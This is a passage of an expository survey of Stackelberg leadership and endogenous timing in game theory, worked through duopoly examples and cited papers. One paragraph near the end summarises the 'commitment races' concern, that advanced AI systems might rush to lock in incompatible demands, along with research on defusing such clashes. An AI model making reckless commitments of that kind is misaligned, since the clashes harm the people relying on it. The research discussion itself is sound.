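Both firms earn less on average when firm 1 leads, although consumers gain from the greater output when demand is high. The leader's loss is under 1% in this example. The loss approaches 5% if an intercept of 12 is very rare and the other two are equally likely, but in that case the follower gains. Signalling games like this usually have several equilibria, and these figures are for the one in which the leader reveals demand with the smallest possible output cuts.

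The theorem on unique replies does not rule this out. Firm 1's Nash strategy is a rule that sets output at 4.44, 2.94 or 1.94, depending on demand. If firm 2 could see only the rule, firm 1 could commit to it and earn its Nash profit of 10.73. But firm 2 sees the output itself, draws a conclusion about demand and changes its reply.

### Why the leader moves first anyway

In *Endogenous Sequencing of Firm Decisions* (1993), the economist George Mailath modeled a market with three levels of demand in which the better-informed firm can move first or wait. He found that the firm moves first whatever it has learned, even though it can earn less on average than in simultaneous play.

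This happens because the firm decides when to move after it has learned demand. Suppose firm 2 expects firm 1 to wait at all three demand levels in the example above. When A is 7, firm 1 earns only 3.78 by waiting, because firm 2 produces too much for a weak market. If firm 1 instead moves first and produces 1.9, a firm that had learned demand was higher would not want to copy it, so firm 2 should believe that demand is low. Firm 1 then earns about 4.85.

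Once firm 1 no longer waits when demand is lowest, waiting becomes a sign of better demand, and firm 2 raises its output to 3.5. If firm 1 knows A is 9, it would now earn 7.56 by waiting, so it prefers to move first, produce 3 and earn 9. Waiting would then reveal that A is 12. In that case firm 1 would earn 16 by waiting and 18 by leading, so it leads too. It would have earned 19.75 by waiting if it also waited at the lower levels of demand. Firm 1 would be better off if it could bind itself to wait before learning anything about demand.

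Albaek (1992), in *Endogenous Timing in a Game with Incomplete Information*, notes that Mailath's result depends on a refinement, an extra rule about what the follower may infer from unexpected moves. Albaek found similar unravelling in a model where each player has private information about its own payoff. Some type of player would always rather reveal itself by moving early than be mistaken for the types that wait, so at least one type moves early.

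Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, found instead that a leader that must fix its output early but can choose whether to reveal it does so only when demand is low. Matsuno's firms sell goods that are imperfect substitutes. Suppose that each firm's price is 12 minus its own output minus half its rival's output. If both firms know this and choose their outputs simultaneously, each earns 23. If only the leader knows demand and must reveal its output, it produces 3.4 and earns 20.6, while the follower produces 5.1 and earns 26.4.

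The two models differ in whether the leader with the best possible news has to cut its output. In the three-level example, firm 2 knows that A is never above 12, so a leader facing the highest demand has no reason to cut its output and is happy to show it. In Matsuno's model, the follower could infer any positive level of demand from an unexpectedly large output, so even the leader with the best news has to cut its output and prefers to hide it. Hiding output therefore makes the most sense when nobody is sure how high demand could go.

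Matsuno also cites Doyle and Snyder's 1999 finding that when a firm in the American car industry announced a production increase, its rivals raised production too. In the ordinary quantity duopoly model, rivals would have cut production. The finding fits the idea that firms treat each other's plans as information about demand.

### When both firms have information

The follower often has some information of its own. Nakamura (2014), in *One-Leader and Multiple-Follower Stackelberg Games with Private Information*, gave every firm a separate, imperfect measurement of demand. When the follower estimates demand, it puts some weight on its own measurement. Let ρ be the remaining weight, which it puts on its prior expectation and on what the leader's output reveals. With one follower and an average intercept of 12, Nakamura's formulas give average outputs of

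6(1 − ρ) for the leader and 3(1 + ρ) for the follower.

A larger output by the leader leaves less demand for the follower, but also suggests that demand is strong. When ρ is 1/3, these effects cancel, the follower does not react, and both firms produce 4 on average, as in Cournot. At higher values of ρ, the follower expands when the leader does, so the leader produces less. If demand varies little, the leader earns about 18(1 − ρ²), which is below its Cournot profit of 16 whenever ρ is above 1/3.

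Competition among followers makes the leader worse off. With n followers, the leader produces nothing once ρ reaches (n + 1)/(3n − 1), which is 3/5 for two followers and 1/2 for three.

In *Stackelberg versus Cournot oligopoly with private information*, Cumbul (2021) compared simultaneous and sequential output choices by firms that each have their own measurement of demand. Expected output, consumer surplus and total surplus are lower when the firms move sequentially, while the price and total profits are higher. When demand is known, all these rankings reverse. The table shows the case of two firms that measure demand equally well and almost without error, so that ρ is close to 1/2, and assumes that the intercept is always close to 12.

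| | Simultaneous play | Firm 1 leads, demand known | Firm 1 leads, private measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of firm 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Output of firm 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Price | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 16 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 16 | 9 | 20.25 |
| Total profit | 32 | 27 | 33.75 |
| Consumers' gain | 32 | 40.5 | 28.1 |
| Total for firms and consumers | 64 | 67.5 | 61.9 |

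With private measurements, leadership leaves the leader and consumers worse off than simultaneous play does. The follower gains more than the leader loses, so the two firms together gain, but society as a whole loses.

Tiny measurement errors can move the outcome far from the case of known demand, a discontinuity that Cumbul notes. The result depends on what the follower would conclude from an unexpected output. If the leader produced 6 instead of 3, the follower would infer that the leader had measured an intercept of about 24. The follower's own measurement is about 12, so it would assume the average, 18, and produce 6. With almost perfect instruments, two such different measurements would hardly ever occur together, and a real follower might decide instead that the leader was trying to claim more of the market. The leader's loss is therefore more believable when measurements are rough.

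The loss also disappears if the leader can show the follower its measurement directly. Formulas in Cumbul (2021), *Acquisition, aggregation, and sharing of information in sequential-move aggregative games*, cover the case where firms see the measurements of the firms that moved before them. The follower then learns nothing new about demand from the leader's output, and average profits return to about 18 and 9. But a forecast is harder to verify than a factory, so Matsuno assumes that the leader cannot prove what it knows.

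Amemiya, Ishihara and Nakamura (2021), in *Pre‐emptive production and market competitiveness in oligopoly with private information*, found that a firm prefers leading to simultaneous play only if it knows less about demand than its rival. Its choice to lead always lowers the industry's total profit. The formulas above show why when there is one follower. Total profit is about 27 + 18ρ − 9ρ², which is below the Cournot total of 32 exactly when ρ is below 1/3, the same range in which the firm earns more by leading.

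In *Simultaneous and Sequential Competition with Asymmetric Information and Externalities*, Cumbul (2026) models three firms and finds that simultaneous play is better for consumers and total surplus than sequential play, as long as neither follower is much better informed than the leader.

### Committing to a range of actions

A leader may be able to narrow its options without settling on one. A firm that builds a large plant, for example, can still choose how much of the capacity to use. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, modelled this in two steps. The leader first publicly picks one set of actions from a given list of sets that together cover all its possible actions. Then both players choose their actions simultaneously, with the leader restricted to the set it picked. This is the ordinary leader-follower game if every set contains a single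 action, and simultaneous play if there is only one set.

In the duopoly with price 12 − q₁ − q₂, committing to a range of outputs can work as well as committing to a single one. Suppose firm 1 can bind itself to produce at least 6. Firm 2 expects 6 and produces 3. Firm 1 would now like to produce 4.5, but the lowest output it can choose is 6, so it produces 6 and earns the full leader's profit of 18.

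Bizzotto and colleagues proved that the leader always gets at least its lowest Cournot payoff if the sets are intervals that do not overlap. The argument is short when there is only one Cournot outcome. In the duopoly, one of the intervals must contain the Cournot output of 4. Suppose it runs from 3 to 5. If firm 2 expected an output of 3, it would produce 4.5, and firm 1 would then prefer 3.75 to 3. If firm 2 expected 5, it would produce 3.5, and firm 1 would prefer 4.25. The only output in the interval from which firm 1 has no reason to move is 4, so it can pick this interval and be sure of a payoff of 16.

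### A set with a gap

The guarantee fails if one of the sets has a gap. In an example by Bizzotto and colleagues, two firms have costs that fall with each extra unit, so that a firm producing x against a rival's y earns x − xy − 0.6x². In simultaneous play, each produces 5/11 and earns 0.124. The leader has to choose between two sets:

- outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3
- all other outputs, which means up to 1/8 or above 1/3.

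If the leader picks the first set, it produces 1/3. It would like to produce slightly more, but cannot. The follower produces 0.556. The leader earns 0.081 and the follower earns 0.185.

The second set contains the Cournot output, but it also allows a bad equilibrium. A follower that expects the leader to produce 1/8 produces 0.729. The leader's best reply would be about 0.226, but that lies in the gap. The leader therefore produces 1/8, as the follower expected, because this earns it 0.0245, while an output just above 1/3 would earn it 0.0236. A leader that fears this outcome picks the first set and accepts a profit of 0.081, about a third less than its Cournot profit.

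This equilibrium requires the leader to be pessimistic about what happens if it picks the second set, since the Cournot outcome is also possible then. A follower might reason that a leader would give up 0.081 only if it expected to do better, and so reply with the Cournot output. This reasoning, called forward induction, rules out some of the bad equilibria but not all. If the players always play the equilibrium that is best for the leader given the set it has picked, the leader gets at least its highest Cournot payoff.

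In the same market, both firms can earn less than they would in simultaneous play. Suppose the leader can commit to any single output except zero and those between 0.41 and 1.55, which it can only commit to together, as one set. It can't commit to its Nash output alone, because that output is in the set. If the leader picks the set and the follower expects it to produce zero, the follower produces 0.833. The leader would then lose money on any positive output in the set, so it produces nothing. Its best alternative is to commit to 1.55, which keeps the follower out of the market. The leader then earns 0.108 and the follower earns nothing, compared with 0.124 each in simultaneous play.

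Such losses occur only when the firms react strongly to each other. Bizzotto and colleagues showed that, under standard conditions, some list of sets can push the leader below its Cournot payoff if the product of the slopes of the two firms' best replies exceeds 1/2. The product is about 0.69 in their example and 1/4 in the duopoly with no costs. For that duopoly, their more general theorem implies that no list of sets can push the leader to a payoff below 16.

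Overlapping intervals can also harm the leader, but only if the game has several Cournot outcomes. In one example, two firms choose locations between 0 and 1 and want to be close to each other. There are three Cournot outcomes, each worth 0.5 to the leader. If the leader has to choose between the ranges 0 to 0.75 and 0.25 to 1, it can end up at 0.75 with the follower at 1 and get only 0.34.

The same results apply when the leader chooses a definite action but the follower learns only which set contains it. The follower's information is then vague but never wrong, whereas a follower who misreads the move has wrong information.

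### Leaders that can add more later

Many commitments work in only one direction. A donor can give again but cannot take a gift back, and a firm can add to its output before the market opens. Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, studied games in which two players act simultaneously in each of two periods and can only add in the second to what they did in the first. They proved that the Cournot outcome is the only equilibrium if and only if neither player would choose more as an ordinary leader than it does in simultaneous play. A player cannot lead by doing less, because the other player knows that it will add more later.

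This removes the harm in Varian's giving game, where the leader gains by giving less. In the example where two people each have wealth 1, both give 1/3, as in simultaneous play, so the total is 2/3 instead of 1/2. The leader loses its advantage, and the follower is better off.

In the quantity duopoly, the leader wants to produce more than its Cournot output, so the only commitment it needs is being unable to reduce its output later. Leadership can therefore survive, but there are many equilibria. Firm 1 may produce anything from 4 to 6, with firm 2 giving its best reply, or the roles may be reversed. Firm 2 can earn more than an ordinary follower by producing early itself. If it produces 3.5 in the first period and firm 1 produces 5, firm 2 earns 12.25 instead of 9. These intermediate outcomes disappear if producing early costs even slightly more than producing late.

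One-sided commitment can also rule out leadership that would have helped both players. Suppose two parties spend money to win a prize, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. The prize is worth 3 to the favourite and 2 to the underdog. In simultaneous play they spend 0.72 and 0.48, and their average payoffs are 1.08 and 0.32. If the underdog could lead, it would spend only 0.33, the favourite would cut its own spending to 0.67, and the payoffs would rise to 1.33 and 0.33. But an underdog that can spend more later cannot commit to spending only 0.33. The favourite can still lead, because it leads by spending more than in simultaneous play. If it spends 1.125, its payoff rises to 1.125 and the underdog's falls to 0.125.

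Being able to cut its price later can hurt a price leader. In the price duopoly described earlier, the leader charges 4.29 and the follower replies with 4.07. The leader would then like to cut its price to 4.02. Romano and Yildirim's result also applies in reverse to players that can only reduce their first choices. So if both firms can cut their announced prices but not raise them, both end up charging 4. Each then earns 32, less than either firm would earn if the leader could not cut its price.

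## Who moves first, and what happens when the message arrives late

A firm can commit fully to an output and still lose by leading if its rival does not learn in time that there is a leader. In the duopoly with price 12 − q₁ − q₂, a firm produces 6 if it believes it leads, 4 if it believes both firms are choosing at once, and 3 if it believes its rival has committed to 6. The table gives the profits for every combination of these outputs, with firm 1's profit first.

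| | Firm 2 produces 6 | Firm 2 produces 4 | Firm 2 produces 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 produces 6 | 0, 0 | 12, 8 | 18, 9 |
| Firm 1 produces 4 | 8, 12 | 16, 16 | 20, 15 |
| Firm 1 produces 3 | 9, 18 | 15, 20 | 18, 18 |

Both firms earn less than their Cournot profit of 16 if both try to lead, or if one leads and the other has not heard about it. Both earn more than 16 if each wrongly believes that the other has committed to 6. Each then produces 3, half of a monopolist's output, and earns 18, while consumer surplus falls from its Cournot level of 32 to 18.

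The same mistakes are almost harmless when firms compete on price. In the price duopoly described earlier, each firm earns 32 when they set prices simultaneously. If both try to lead, each charges 4.29 and earns 33.1. If only one leads and the other charges 4 because it hasn't heard the leader's price, the leader earns 31.8 and the other firm earns 33.1.

### A message that may not arrive

Suppose that firm 1 commits to 6 and that its message to firm 2 fails to arrive with probability d. Firm 2 replies with 3 if it hears the news and otherwise produces 4. On average, firm 1 earns

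18(1 − d) + 12d = 18 − 6d,

which is more than 16 only if the message fails less than one time in three. A late message has the same effect as a lost one here, because each firm chooses only once. Delays in games that unfold over time raise further problems.

Firm 1 can avoid any loss if it knows how likely the message is to fail and that an uninformed rival produces 4. Producing 4 would earn it 16 whether or not the message arrives, and producing slightly more would earn more on average. If half of all messages fail, its best output is about 4.67, which earns an average of 16.3.

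Now let both firms know d, and let both know that firm 1 moves first. If firm 2 hears nothing, the silence tells it nothing about firm 1's output, because messages fail at random. It therefore produces some amount z, its best reply to the output it expects. Firm 1's average profit from an output of q is

q × [12 − q − (1 − d)(12 − q)/2 − dz].

This is largest when (1 + d)q = 6 + 6d − dz. Firm 2 can work out q, so z = (12 − q)/2, and the leader's output is

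q = 6/(1 + d/2).

The leader's output falls continuously from 6, when every message arrives, to the Cournot output of 4, when none does. The last column of the table shows what the leader would earn if it ignored the risk and produced 6 against a rival that produces 4 whenever it receives no message.

| Chance that the message fails | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Leader's profit if it ignores the risk |
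|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 5.71 | 3.14 | 17.96 | 9.88 | 17.4 |
| One third | 5.14 | 3.43 | 17.63 | 11.76 | 16 |
| One half | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 | 15 |
| 90% | 4.14 | 3.93 | 16.27 | 15.45 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 12 |

The leader's profit never falls below 16 when the firms agree on d. The follower still earns less than in simultaneous play, as it does with perfect communication. Both firms lose only if they disagree about the timing, with firm 1 acting as if firm 2 will hear its message and firm 2 acting as if there were no leader.

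A lost message also hurts the leader much less than a misread one. If 1% of messages are lost, the leader still earns almost exactly 18, whereas in Bagwell's model a 1% chance of misreading leaves the Cournot outcome as the only pure-strategy equilibrium. Bagwell's follower can dismiss an unexpected message as an error. If messages can be lost but not misread, the follower can trust and respond to any that arrive, so the leader keeps some influence as long as some get through.

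The follower, firm 2, earns more as the message becomes less reliable, so it would like firm 1 to know that firm 2 is hard to reach. Firm 1 must know this before choosing its output. If firm 2 cuts off communication without telling firm 1, firm 1 will still produce 6, and firm 2 can earn at most 9.

### Who wants to lead

Whether both firms are likely to claim the lead depends on who gains from it. The control theorist Tamer Başar sorted games this way in a 1973 article, an early version of which appeared in Ho, Basar and Chu's *Notes on Decision and Control* (1972). In his first two examples, a pursuer and an evader each steer for a fixed time, and steering takes effort. The pursuer wants the final distance between them to be small, while the evader wants it to be large. In the third example, both want it to be large.

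The table gives their payoffs as multiples of the squared starting distance, with player 1's first. Player 1 is the pursuer in the first two games. The middle column gives the solutions to the same games when both players move simultaneously.

| | Player 1 leads | Simultaneous play | Player 2 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want player 2 to lead | −0.40, 0.04 | −0.44, 0.11 | −0.33, 0.14 |
| Each wants to lead | −2.08, 0.07 | −3.75, 0.63 | −2.11, 0.78 |
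| Each wants to follow | 4.5, 12 | 3, 3 | 12, 4.5 |

Başar called the first game concurrent because the players agree on who should lead without bargaining. The second game differs only in its penalties on steering, which are now heavier for the pursuer than for the evader. This makes each player want to lead, as in the quantity duopoly. Başar expected the player that processes its data faster to announce its plan first. He warned, though, that if the announcement arrives late, the other player may also announce a leader's plan, not knowing that it is too late. The resulting pair of plans is not an equilibrium.

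Başar called the third case a stalemate. Each player waits for the other to announce a plan, although both would do better than in simultaneous play whichever of them led. The price duopoly has the same structure. Başar thought such players would have to negotiate, but did not say how.

Each firm in the quantity duopoly would like to move before the other, so it is unclear why they would choose simultaneously, as the Cournot outcome assumes. In 1991 Rosenthal proposed a test for this problem. He called an equilibrium of simultaneous play commitment robust if neither player could do better by moving first and showing the other its move. The Cournot outcome fails this test because leading raises a firm's profit from 16 to 18.

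Rosenthal regarded his conditions as necessary for any equilibrium when players can commit. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, questioned whether they were. Two firms might each want to lead but stay at the Cournot outcome for fear that the other could be committing at the same moment. To test this, van Damme and Hurkens needed a model in which the players choose the order of moves.

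### Choosing a date or choosing an output

Hamilton and Slutsky proposed two such models in 1990. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Hoffmann and Rota-Graziosi, 2010) studies the one in which players first choose only a date. Each player announces whether it will move early or late and must keep to that choice. If both choose the same date, they play simultaneously. Otherwise, the early player leads and the late one follows.

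In the quantity duopoly, a firm earns more by choosing the early date, whatever its rival does. It earns 18 instead of 16 if its rival chooses the late date, and 16 instead of 9 if its rival chooses the early one. Both firms therefore choose the early date, and the result is the Cournot outcome. In the price duopoly, a firm does better by choosing a different date from its rival, so there are two equilibria with a leader.

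Hoffmann and Rota-Graziosi extended the analysis to games such as contests, where a player's best reply may first rise and then fall as its rival does more. They showed that a leader emerges only if at least one player would rather follow than play simultaneously. In the contest described earlier, the underdog chooses to move early and the favourite chooses to move late, and both do better than in simultaneous play.

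If leading is no worse for either player than simultaneous play, no equilibrium of the timing game leaves either player worse off than in the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A player who would do worse as a follower can choose the early date instead, which guarantees it at least its simultaneous-play payoff, whatever its rival chooses.

The protection disappears in Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, where a player that moves early commits to an action without knowing whether its rival is also moving early. A player that waits sees any early move before replying. Van Damme and Hurkens used this model for the quantity duopoly, where it has three pure equilibria. In two of them, one firm commits to its Stackelberg leader output while the other waits, and in the third, both firms commit early to their Cournot outputs.

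They set the third equilibrium aside because a firm that commits to its Cournot output never does better than if it had waited, and sometimes does worse. That leaves the two equilibria in which one firm leads. The follower earns 9 instead of the 16 it would earn under Cournot, and moving early would not help it. If it also committed early, to an output of 4, it would earn 8, because the leader is producing 6.

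The formula for lost messages reappears in this model, with the chance that firm 2 moves early replacing the chance that a message fails. Suppose firm 2 moves early with probability x and otherwise waits. If firm 1 commits to 6/(1 + x/2) and firm 2 produces its best reply to that output at either date, neither firm can gain by changing its plan. A higher x raises firm 2's profit, just as a higher chance of a lost message does. Like the third pure equilibrium, these mixed equilibria are fragile because firm 2 never loses by waiting and would gain if firm 1 also waited.

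The model also resolved van Damme and Hurkens's question about Rosenthal's test. In their example, two players each choose between two options. Each gets 2 if both choose the better option, 1 if both choose the worse one, and nothing if their choices differ. Only the outcome worth 2 is commitment robust, because a player who moved first would choose the better option and the other would follow.

The outcome worth 1 can still occur in equilibrium when both players can choose when to move. Suppose each expects that if both wait, they will choose at random and get 2/3 on average. If each also expects the other to commit to the worse option immediately, doing the same secures 1 and avoids the risk that both wait. In another equilibrium, both players randomize over all their plans and average 14/15, less than the 1 each would get if both settled on the worse option.

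Van Damme and Hurkens found that the bad outcome is vulnerable. If the players were certain that they would both choose the worse option after waiting, neither would have any reason to commit to it early, so each could safely commit to the better option. But to rule the bad outcome out altogether, Van Damme and Hurkens had to assume that equilibria result from gradual adjustment. They found it remarkable that so strong an assumption was needed when the players' interests coincide completely.

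Mixed equilibria of simultaneous play are much less durable, surviving only if neither player would gain by moving first. A player who expects the other to randomize early would rather wait and see the result, and once it waits, the other would rather commit to its best move as leader.

### Which firm takes the risk

If two firms both want to lead, the one with more to gain and less to lose from trying may become the leader. Suppose firm 2 in the duopoly has a unit cost of 1 and firm 1's is still zero. Firm 1 would produce 6.5 if it led, and firm 2 would produce 5 if it led instead. If each firm can only commit to its leader output or wait, the profits are as follows, with firm 1's first.

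| | Firm 2 commits to 5 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 commits to 6.5 | 3.25, −2.5 | 21.1, 5.1 |
| Firm 1 waits | 12.25, 12.5 | 18.8, 11.1 |

Firm 1 gains 2.3 by committing if firm 2 waits, and loses 9 if firm 2 commits too. It should therefore commit if it thinks the chance that firm 2 will commit is below 21%. Firm 2's corresponding gain and loss are 1.4 and 7.6, so it should commit only if it thinks the chance that firm 1 will commit is below 16%. Firm 1, the low-cost firm, can tolerate more risk, and if both firms understand this, they may both expect it to lead.

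Van Damme and Hurkens proved this in the full model, where firms can commit to any output. They used Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, which starts from players' uncertainty about which equilibrium to expect and traces how their beliefs adjust. In *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004), they applied the same theory to price competition, where each firm would rather follow. The low-cost firm again leads, this time because the high-cost firm gains more from following and holds out longer. Comparing only two options per firm, as in the table above, gives the right answer for quantities but the wrong one for prices.

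Total profit in the price model is also higher when the low-cost firm leads, although that firm would rather follow. Van Damme and Hurkens suggested that the result may help explain why the largest firm in an industry often leads on price. But the argument concerns what careful reasoners would expect of each other, and it does not identify a leader if costs are equal.

With equal costs, each firm should commit to 6 only if it thinks the chance that its rival will commit is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the firms can only commit to 6 or wait, there is also an equilibrium in which each commits with that probability. Both commit about 3% of the time, and each earns 14.7 on average, so the option to lead makes both firms worse off than in the Cournot outcome. This equilibrium depends on the restriction to two options, because a firm that could choose any output would commit to about 5.1 against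 such a rival.

### When nobody controls the timing

Players may not know how likely each order of moves is. In *Impact of asynchrony on the behavior of rational selfish agents*, Ilcinkas and Pelc (2007) assume that an adversary decides whether the players move simultaneously or one sees the other's move first. Each player chooses a default move and a reply to every move it might see, and judges this plan by its own worst result across the possible timings.

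A firm with this attitude would not try to lead in the quantity duopoly. If its rival's default is 4 and the rival gives its best reply to anything it sees, a default of 6 could leave the firm with a profit of only 12, while a default of 4 earns it 16 whatever the timing. More generally, Ilcinkas and Pelc proved that any pure equilibrium of simultaneous play remains an equilibrium when an adversary controls the timing.

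The adversary can also create new equilibria, some of them better for both players. The first number in each cell of the example is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

In simultaneous play, the row player always does better with Down, so the column player chooses Right. The row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2. Now suppose that the adversary controls the timing, and that the column player plays Left by default but replies to Up with Left and to Down with Right. The row player's best plan is to play Up by default and Down if it sees the column player's move. This guarantees it at least 2. If it played Down by default, it could get only 1, because the column player might see the move and reply with Right.

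The column player also has no better plan, since a default of Right could leave it with nothing. If the players then move simultaneously, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 3, and both do better than in the Nash equilibrium. But if the row player sees Left before moving, it chooses Down, and the column player gets 1 instead of its Nash payoff of 2.

This equilibrium relies on extreme pessimism. A row player that cared about its average payoff would stick with Up only if it thought the column player was at least as likely to see its move as to move at the same time. Ilcinkas and Pelc also proved that a pure equilibrium always exists under an adversary when the players' interests are strictly opposed, or when each has only two moves. They conjectured that one exists in every two-player game.

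Delay can also be deliberate. *Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2024) models two political factions that both dislike the status quo but prefer different reforms. Chances to commit arrive at random, and a faction that commits forces the other to accept its reform or keep the status quo. A "soft" faction would accept the other's reform if it had to, while a "hard" one would not, and at first neither faction knows the other's type.

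Yao's example of how this can go wrong comes from the US House of Representatives in 2017. Republican leaders brought to the floor a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the country's main health insurance law. The Freedom Caucus, the party's ultraconservative wing, wanted a more radical repeal and withheld its votes, so the law that both wings opposed stayed in place.

A hard faction in the model commits at its first chance. A soft faction lets early chances pass, because the longer the other side stays silent, the less likely it is to be hard. But if the soft faction waits too long, another soft faction may commit first.

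Suppose a soft faction values its own reform at 3, the other faction's reform at 2 and the status quo at 0. Hard factions get a chance to commit once a month on average, and soft factions once every three months. If each side initially thinks the other is equally likely to be hard or soft, then under Yao's formula a soft faction should pass up every chance to commit for the first 1.1 months. When a soft faction faces a hard one, this delay cuts the risk of a stalemate from 25% to about 8%. If a stalemate still occurs, both factions are worse off than they would be under the hard faction's reform, which the soft faction would have accepted.

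The leader in this model makes a binding commitment, and the follower sees it perfectly. The harm arises because the leader does not know the follower's payoffs. Yao found that frequent leaks about which factions are soft reduce the damage. Once a leak exposes a soft faction, the opposing faction wants to commit immediately, whatever its own type, so the exposed faction learns less from silence and waits longer. Yao assumes that the factions do not mind waiting. If delay itself harmed them, leaks would help less.

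Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, also discusses the temptation to commit before learning enough. He worries that advanced AI systems, or any agents that choose purely by expected consequences, will rush to bind themselves before their rivals do and lock in incompatible demands. One reply is that a sensible agent can make excessive demands unprofitable. If someone demands $6 of a $10 prize that the agent would split equally, the agent can accept with a probability just below 5/6, so that the demand earns less than $5 on average. This deters only a rival that knows about the policy before committing, and the two sides may disagree about what is fair. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) had a note added within days that reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center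 on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. It proposes letting both keep their demands but agree in advance on a less harmful way to handle a clash. In the duopoly, such an agreement might return both firms to 4 whenever both had committed to 6. That would prevent the loss but also remove the main reason for not trying to lead. The agenda treats that incentive to demand more as an open problem.

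### Why confirmations do not settle the matter

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows why confirming each message can fail to prevent these collisions. In the game, two players normally do best if both choose A, but occasionally conditions change and they do best if both choose B. Each player gets 1 if they match on the right option. A player that chooses B alone loses 2, and all other payoffs are 0.

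Only player 1 sees the change. Its computer automatically sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Each player sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

If player 2 has received nothing, conditions have probably not changed, so it chooses A. If player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation, either its message failed, which has probability ε, or the message arrived and the confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, so player 2 has probably heard nothing and will choose A. Player 1 therefore chooses A as well.

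The same reasoning applies one step later. If player 2 has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more, it is more likely that its confirmation was lost than that player 1's answer was. Player 1 is then probably in the position just described and will choose A, so player 2 does too. The argument repeats for every later message, so even after a hundred successful confirmations, both players choose A and get nothing, although both know they would each get 1 if they both chose B.

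The players lack common knowledge, which requires that each player knows about the change, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds a step to this chain but never completes it. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. The result relies, however, on both players being certain of each other's rationality at every step. If there is a little doubt about this, a player may reasonably act on the messages it has received.

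The difficulty affects players that must change their actions together, such as two firms that will each adopt a new technical standard only if sure that the other will. A leader that commits without waiting for a reply needs only one message to get through. In the quantity duopoly, the leader therefore keeps a small part of its advantage even when nine in ten messages fail.

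## Leadership over time and models with built-in delays

In a game with several dates, the value of leading depends on how far ahead the leader can commit. A global leader commits at the start for the whole game, while a stagewise leader moves first at each date but cannot commit to its later moves. The theorem on unique replies guarantees a global leader at least its Nash payoff, because the leader can commit to its entire Nash plan. A stagewise leader cannot do this, and it can get less than its Nash payoff even if it gains from moving first at every date.

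In *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria*, Martín-Herrán and Rubio describe two forms a global leader's plan can take. An open-loop plan fixes the leader's action at each date in advance. A feedback rule makes the action depend on the current state, such as the amount of oil left in a field. A stagewise leader announces neither. In *A Verification Theorem for Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Games in Feedback Information Pattern*, Huang and Shi (2021) describe its advantage at each point in time as only instantaneous.

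### A shop that has to open first

If the public buys 12 − p units at a retail price of p, the numbers in the supply-chain model match those in the quantity duopoly. When the maker and the shop move simultaneously, the maker charges 4 and each firm earns 16. When the maker leads, it charges 6 and earns 18, while the shop earns 9. The model can be extended with an earlier stage in which the shop decides whether to pay 12 to open.

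| | Wholesale price | Maker's profit | Shop's profit after paying to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous pricing | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Maker leads stagewise | No trade | 0 | 0 |
| Maker leads globally | 5.07 | 17.6 | 0 |

A stagewise leader will charge 6 once the shop is open. The shop foresees this and stays closed, because the 9 it would earn does not cover the opening cost. Both firms get less than in simultaneous play, and consumers have nothing to buy. The maker's price is binding and visible when it is set, and the shop has a single best reply to it. But the condition that the leader can commit to its Nash strategy fails, because at the first stage the maker cannot bind itself to charge 4 at the second.

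The same reasoning applies to any game with two stages. Let x be the position that the players reach after the first stage. Let N₁(x) be the leader's second-stage payoff from simultaneous play, and S₁(x) its payoff from leading. The static proof gives

S₁(x) ≥ N₁(x) for every x.

But the follower's second-stage payoff also changes, from N₂(x) to S₂(x), and the follower takes this into account at the first stage. Even if the leader repeats its Nash move at that stage, the follower may reply differently and bring about a different position, x′. The leader then gets S₁(x′) instead of N₁(x), and S₁(x′) may not be larger. In the example, leading would raise the maker's profit from 16 to 18 if the shop opened, but the shop stays closed because the maker leads.

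A global leader avoids the problem by fixing its wholesale price w before the shop decides. It could earn 16 by copying its Nash price of 4, but it can earn more by charging the highest price at which the shop will still open. The shop earns (12 − w)²/4 before paying the opening cost of 12, so it will open as long as w is no more than about 5.07.

### Plans that the leader later wants to break

Once the shop has paid to open, the maker would rather charge 6 than 5.07, because its profit would rise from 17.6 to 18. The plan to charge 5.07 was the best one at the start but no longer is, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, traces their long interest in it to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott.

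Hungerländer distinguishes two degrees of time consistency. A plan is weakly time consistent if the rest of it still solves the remaining game, provided that everyone has followed it so far. It is strongly time consistent if this holds whatever the players have done before. The maker's promise of 5.07 is not even weakly time consistent. The stagewise solution is strongly time consistent because players find it by working backwards from the last date, choosing the best moves from every position they might reach.

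Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, prove that the maker's temptation arises throughout a standard class of continuous-time games, not only in a game with an opening cost. In a linear-quadratic game, the state changes in proportion to its own level and to the players' actions, and each player's cost is a weighted sum of squares. In the simplest version, the state is a single number and there is no noise.

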